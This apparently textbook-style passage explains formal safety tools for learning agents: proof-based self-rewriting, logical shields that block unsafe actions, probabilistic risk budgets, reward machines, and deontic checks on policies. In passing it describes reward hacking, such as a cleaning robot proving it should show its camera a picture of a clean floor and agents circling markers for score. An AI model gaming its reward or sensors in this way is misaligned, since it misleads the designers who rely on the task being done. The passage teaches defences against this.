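A test result covers only the tasks in the test. Suppose a new version deletes a user's files in 1.5% of tasks. It would have about a 5% chance of completing 200 independent tasks without deleting any files, so about four out of 80 such versions would pass. Each later rewrite also needs testing, because a good score for one version doesn't guarantee a good score for the next. A valid proof from true axioms would cover every situation the axioms describe, and the Gödel machine's target theorem would cover all later rewrites as well.

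But a proof is only as good as its axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom adds 3 to the total reward whenever two input bits are both 1. If a cleaning robot's camera sets those bits when the floor looks clean, holding a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera also earns 3. The robot could then validly prove that it should rewrite itself to hold up the picture. Version 114 manipulated its markers in much the same way, without a proof.

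False axioms about the environment can do more damage. Suppose one axiom is that pressing a lever always sets both bits to 1. The machine presses the lever, reads two zeros, and adds this observation to its theory. The theory now contains a contradiction, so the machine can prove any statement from it, including the target theorem for a rewrite that erases the whole program.

Schmidhuber notes that probabilities avoid some of these contradictions. If an axiom gives each press a 99% chance of reward, an occasional press without one does not contradict it. He recommends using probabilities to describe the machine's hardware too, since any physical computer makes errors. A proof would then establish only that a rewrite is probably an improvement.

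## Learned choices limited by logical rules

A cleaning robot that chose its actions by Oesterheld and colleagues' auction would eventually go down the stairs to test a bad hypothesis, unless a designer had removed that move from its options. A shield is a component, built from a logical rule, that removes such forbidden actions before the agent carries out a learned policy's choice. The learned policy still chooses among the permitted actions.

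### Rules about what happens over time

Designers often write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about an endless sequence of steps. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has four operators:

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true at every step from now on.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.

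For the cleaning robot, "never enter the stairs" is G ¬stairs, and "always eventually recharge" is G F recharge. G F recharge means that at every step the robot still has a recharge ahead of it, so it keeps returning to its charger forever. F G recharge would require the robot to go to the charger at some point and stay there for good.

Classical shields enforce only safety formulas. A safety formula is one whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. G ¬stairs ("never fall down the stairs") is a safety formula, because a robot that has fallen has broken it whatever it does later. G F recharge ("always recharge again eventually") isn't one, because a robot that hasn't recharged for a year could still do so tomorrow. A designer can turn recharging into a safety rule by adding a deadline, such as "never go more than 100 steps without recharging". Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray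 (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, enforce periodic recharging and visits with deadlines throughout learning, though so far only in simulation.

### How a program computes a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the world. The model must include everything the world might do that matters to the rule, but it doesn't need to include how likely each event is.

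One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, while the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Within these limits, the agent has to learn how to save energy, because nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

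The program treats this as a game in which the world tries to make the agent break the rule:

1. It combines the rule and the model into a set of game states. Each state records what matters for the rule, such as the water level and how recently the valve changed. The tank has 602 states.
2. It marks every state that breaks the rule as lost.
3. It also marks a state as lost if the world can force the agent from there into a lost state, whatever the agent does.
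4. It repeats step 3 until it finds no more lost states.
5. In each remaining state, the shield allows exactly those actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

The tank's shield prevents the valve from being opened when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, which would raise the level from 93 to 99. When the level gets too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve is closed.

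The same steps protect the cleaning robot. Suppose its floor is slippery, so a move forward takes it one or two squares towards the stairs, and the last square before the stairs is so steep that the robot always slides down from it. The stairs and the steep square are both lost. Two or three squares from the stairs, the robot can still turn back, but the shield forbids moving forward because that might take it onto the steep square or down the stairs. From four squares away, the shield allows it to move forward.

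The robot can now learn by trial and error which patches of dirt to clean first. Its random exploratory moves come only from the permitted actions, so it doesn't have to fall down the stairs to learn to avoid them. In the cliff-walking task, Sarsa learned to keep away from the edge because exploratory steps sometimes took it off the cliff. A shield would block those steps, so the shortest path would be safe even while the agent explores.

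### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of the safe actions, and the learner picks one. A post-posed shield replaces the learner's chosen action only if it is unsafe. The learner can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

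A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that no longer learns, and the policy needs no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn from a correction. Suppose the robot chooses to move forward and the shield makes it turn instead. The agent assigns the reward that followed to turning, and it can assign moving forward either a penalty or the same reward. If both get the same reward, choosing "forward" on that square has the same result as choosing "turn", so the agent may keep choosing it. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

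Learning methods that are guaranteed to find the best policy keep that guarantee when a shield limits their actions, but the learner may need the shield's memory as part of its input. In the tank, the shield permits different actions at the same water level depending on how long ago the valve changed. Without that information, the learner would get different results from the same choice at the same water level.

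### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task:

- **Grid worlds.** A robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls. In one world it also had to leave any bomb within two steps, and in the other it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only robots without a shield had episodes with negative total reward.
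- **A simulated car.** A deep Q-network learned to drive around a block. With a shield it learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- **Seaquest, an Atari game.** The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same.
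- **The water tank.** Q-learning and Sarsa found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

Large penalties for unsafe actions were not a good substitute for a shield. In the world with bombs, an unshielded robot trained with such penalties never earned as much reward as the others. Penalties could also hurt the performance of shielded robots. In the world with the opponent, the only robot to find the best route ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield corrected its choices.

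These were favourable conditions for a shield. The grid-world models were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the network had only the screen image. The experiments therefore didn't test whether a shield still works when it has to infer the state from observations.

### What the guarantee depends on

A shield guarantees safety only if its model is correct. If the world violates the model, Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts the game as won, because no strategy can cover a world that doesn't fit the model. If a burst pipe raises the tank's level faster than the model allows, the shield then permits every action. A designer would probably want an alarm or a fixed emergency procedure at that point.

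Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model their method's main downside, but consider some model unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that reduces the work of building one when the environment is itself a program. One command writes the formal model of a grid world, and the tool computes the shield once before training. *RECREG* (2026) describes a shield that can work without a model by estimating the risk of a violation from experience. Its deep-network version does use a learned model, and the safety guarantee for that version holds only if the model is well calibrated.

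The shield must also recognise the situation correctly. If its sensor reports the third square from the stairs as the fourth, the shield will permit a move it should forbid.

Finally, the agent must always have at least one permitted action. A robot switched on while on the slope has none, so no shield can help it. Conflicting rules cause the same problem. Seaquest's ban on surfacing without divers applies only while there is enough oxygen. Without that condition, a submarine with no divers and little oxygen would break one rule by surfacing and the other by staying down. The program can detect such a conflict before the agent runs, but it can't determine which rule should take priority.

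### Permitting a small risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a forbidden state, however small the chance. In the stairs example, moving forward was worth +4.9 on average when the risk of a fall was 1%, but a classical shield would always block it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a shield may block most of an agent's actions.

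Small risks add up, so allowing every action that adds only a little risk doesn't solve the problem. If the robot may take a 1% risk at each of ten patches of dirt, its chance of falling at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The shield therefore has to limit the total risk, and Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that does this can't be both safe and as permissive as possible.

Their proof uses an example in which the total risk may not exceed 50%. The agent ends up in one of two places with equal probability. In each place, one action is harmless and the other leads to certain disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action only in the first place is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the second. A shield that has access only to the history so far can't determine which policy the agent is following. If it permits both policies, it also permits an agent to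 take the disastrous action in both places, which makes the total risk 100%.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by making the agent commit in advance. Their shield tracks a budget, the risk the agent may still take. With each action, the agent sets a budget for each situation that might follow, and the average of these budgets may not exceed the current one. In the example, it could assign 100% to the first place and 0% to the second, or the reverse, but not 100% to both. They prove that every policy the shield permits is safe and, under certain assumptions, that the shield doesn't lower the best reward a safe policy can earn.

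Their shield also works when the probabilities are unknown. It uses samples to calculate a range for each probability and assumes the worst values within those ranges. Suppose the cleaning robot has moved forward 50 times without a fall. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 7%. With a limit of 1%, the shield would permit the move only after 368 trials in a row without a fall. The robot could fall during trials on a real staircase, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took their samples from a simulator.

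The experiments covered two versions each of three tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pac-Man. With few or moderately many samples, shields that used single estimates often exceeded the permitted risk, although their agents often earned high rewards. The new shields met the safety requirement wherever the program could build them. With few samples they reduced rewards considerably, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield. With up to 20,000 samples per action in each state, rewards came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The proof is better evidence of safety than the measured safety rates, which each came from only 15 test episodes per training run, over three runs.

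### Leaving some choices open in a logical program

While a shield states what the agent must not do, Golog, the programming language that builds on Reiter's axioms, lets a designer outline what the agent should do and leave gaps. A Golog program has sequences, conditions and loops, like an ordinary program, but it can also contain an instruction such as "choose a dirty room and clean it". The interpreter fills each gap by proving from the axioms that a choice allows the program to finish. If several choices do, plain Golog provides no basis for choosing among them.

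Craig Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues added such a reason in 2000 with DTGolog, short for decision-theoretic Golog. The designer also supplies rewards and the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the interpreter fills the gaps with the choices that have the highest expected utility. Suppose the cleaning robot has enough battery for one more room. Cleaning the kitchen earns a reward of 30, but people are walking through it, so the robot has a 60% chance of finishing. Cleaning the hall earns 20, with a 95% chance of finishing. The expected utility is 18 for the kitchen and 19 for the hall, so the robot cleans the hall.

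The outline also makes the calculation smaller. Rens (2010) explains in *A Belief-Desire-Intention Architecture with a Logic-Based Planner for Agents in Stochastic Domains* that a Golog program restricts which actions the planner has to search. Ten rooms can be cleaned in 3,628,800 different orders. If the program requires the five upstairs rooms to be cleaned before the five downstairs, 14,400 orders remain. However, DTGolog never evaluates an order that the programmer ruled out, even if it is the best. DTGolog also doesn't learn, so someone has to supply the numbers. Rens extended it to robots whose position is uncertain and which must plan with a probability for each place they might be.

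*Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic* (Poole, 1995) uses rules to derive the utilities themselves. In Poole's example, one option is worth 5.9 on average and a second 5.4. After a negative reading from a noisy sensor, the expected value of the second option rises to about 6.7, so the agent should switch. A third option is worth 4 whatever the facts are, and its rule includes none of them, so the program can evaluate it without going through every case.

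### Defining the reward by a formal rule

A reward machine applies logic to the reward and does not restrict the agent's actions. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that someone usually has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent might as well be shown how it works. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) gives the formal definition. A labelling function detects events, such as "the robot has the mail". These events move the machine between a finite number of states, and the current state determines which reward function applies.

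*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a machine with two states for the task of delivering mail to an office. The agent earns nothing in the starting state. Picking up the mail moves the machine to the other state, where reaching the office can earn a reward. A designer could use a longer chain of states to make a racing boat pass its markers in order. Circling back to a marker would earn nothing, because the machine would already be in a state that rewards only reaching the next one.

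An agent with access to the reward machine can learn more from each step. If it walks down a corridor without the mail, it can compute what reward the same step would have earned with the mail, and update its value estimates for both cases. In Toro Icarte and Klassen's experiments, agents that used the machine's structure needed less experience and ended up with better policies.

However, a reward machine does not forbid any action, so an agent can still fall down the stairs while it learns that falling is penalised. The reward is also only as accurate as the labelling function. A reward machine that relied on the same faulty check would have rewarded the NetHack agent that hallucinated an Oracle.

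### Which temporal goals an agent can learn with a guarantee

An LTL formula can also serve directly as the goal, with the agent trying to maximise the probability that the formula comes true. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a "probably approximately correct" guarantee is possible only for formulas that are always decided within a fixed number of steps. This guarantee means that, for any margin and any confidence level below 100%, the learner can produce, after a finite number of interactions, a policy that is within that margin of the best one with at least that confidence. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" qualifies, but F charger, G ¬stairs and G F recharge do not.

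Their explanation uses two worlds that look almost the same. Suppose a robot has two buttons, and most presses do nothing. Each press of one button has a small probability p of opening the way to the charger, while each press of the other has the same probability of locking the robot out for good. The robot doesn't know which button is which. It will eventually reach the charger if it keeps pressing the right one, however small p is, but never if it keeps pressing the wrong one.

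Until a press has some effect, the robot can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. If each press has at most a probability p of having an effect, the chance that any of N presses does is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 10,000 presses and a p of one in a million, that is about 1%. More presses would help, but for any number the designer fixes in advance, p could be so small that the robot almost certainly learns nothing. The rule "Never get locked out" also fails in the same two worlds.

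A deadline removes the difficulty because rare events hardly matter within a limited time. With 100 steps and a p of one in a million, even the right button works only about 0.01% of the time, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success. Discounting rewards has a similar effect because events in the distant future count for very little.

The theorem concerns only guarantees, and an agent may still learn such goals well in practice. A designer can also get a guarantee by giving the agent some information about the world. If p is known to be at least one in a thousand, about 3,000 presses give a 95% chance of seeing an effect. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this kind of assumption when their program isn't given the possible transitions. A classical shield can enforce G ¬stairs because its designer has supplied a model of which moves might lead to the stairs.

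### Checking a learned policy against obligations

Logic can also help identify the rules a trained agent already follows. In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use deontic logic, the logic of what an agent ought to do, for this purpose. Under their definition, an agent ought to ensure A if every action with the highest expected utility guarantees A.

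In one example, an agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a value of 10 or 5 with equal chances, an average of 7.5. The second leads to a further choice between a certain 7 and a gamble that averages 6.8, so the second action is worth 7. The agent should therefore take the first action. Some fact B is true in both of that action's outcomes, so the agent ought to ensure B.

In this logic an agent never has an obligation that it can't fulfil, and its obligations never conflict. However, all the obligations come from one utility function, so whoever chose the numbers has already settled any conflict between people's values, well or badly. The boat in CoastRunners would have been obliged to go in circles if that was the best way to score. The logic is useful because it turns such hidden consequences into statements that a designer can read and reject.

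Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend the definition from single actions to whole policies and add a way to correct them. In their example, a drone must carry biohazardous material to a hospital. Its reward is 10 at the hospital and -1 on every other square, and each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The reward favours the shortest route, but the designer also wants the drone to avoid a children's playground in, say, at least 75% of its possible flights. One algorithm checks whether the best policy meets this requirement, and can handle models with tens of thousands of states. If the policy fails, another algorithm calculates how small changes to it would affect the reward and the probability of avoiding the playground, then adjusts the policy step by step until it meets the requirement.

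Suppose the direct route avoids the playground 60% of the time, while a detour avoids it 90% of the time but lowers the score by four points. Taking the detour on half of all flights avoids the playground exactly 75% of the time and lowers the average score by two points. A penalty in the reward could not easily produce this mix. The detour prevents an average of 0.3 visits per flight, so with a penalty of 13 points per visit the drone always flies direct, and with a penalty of 14 it always takes the detour. Stating the obligation lets the designer set the probability directly, but it also permits a policy that takes the riskier route on every second flight, which the playground's neighbours might not accept as meeting the obligation.

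This method changes the policy before the drone flies and, unlike a shield, doesn't intervene during the flight. It calculates the probabilities from a model of the drone's movements, so if the wind is stronger than the model assumes, a policy that passed the check may still take the drone over the playground too often.
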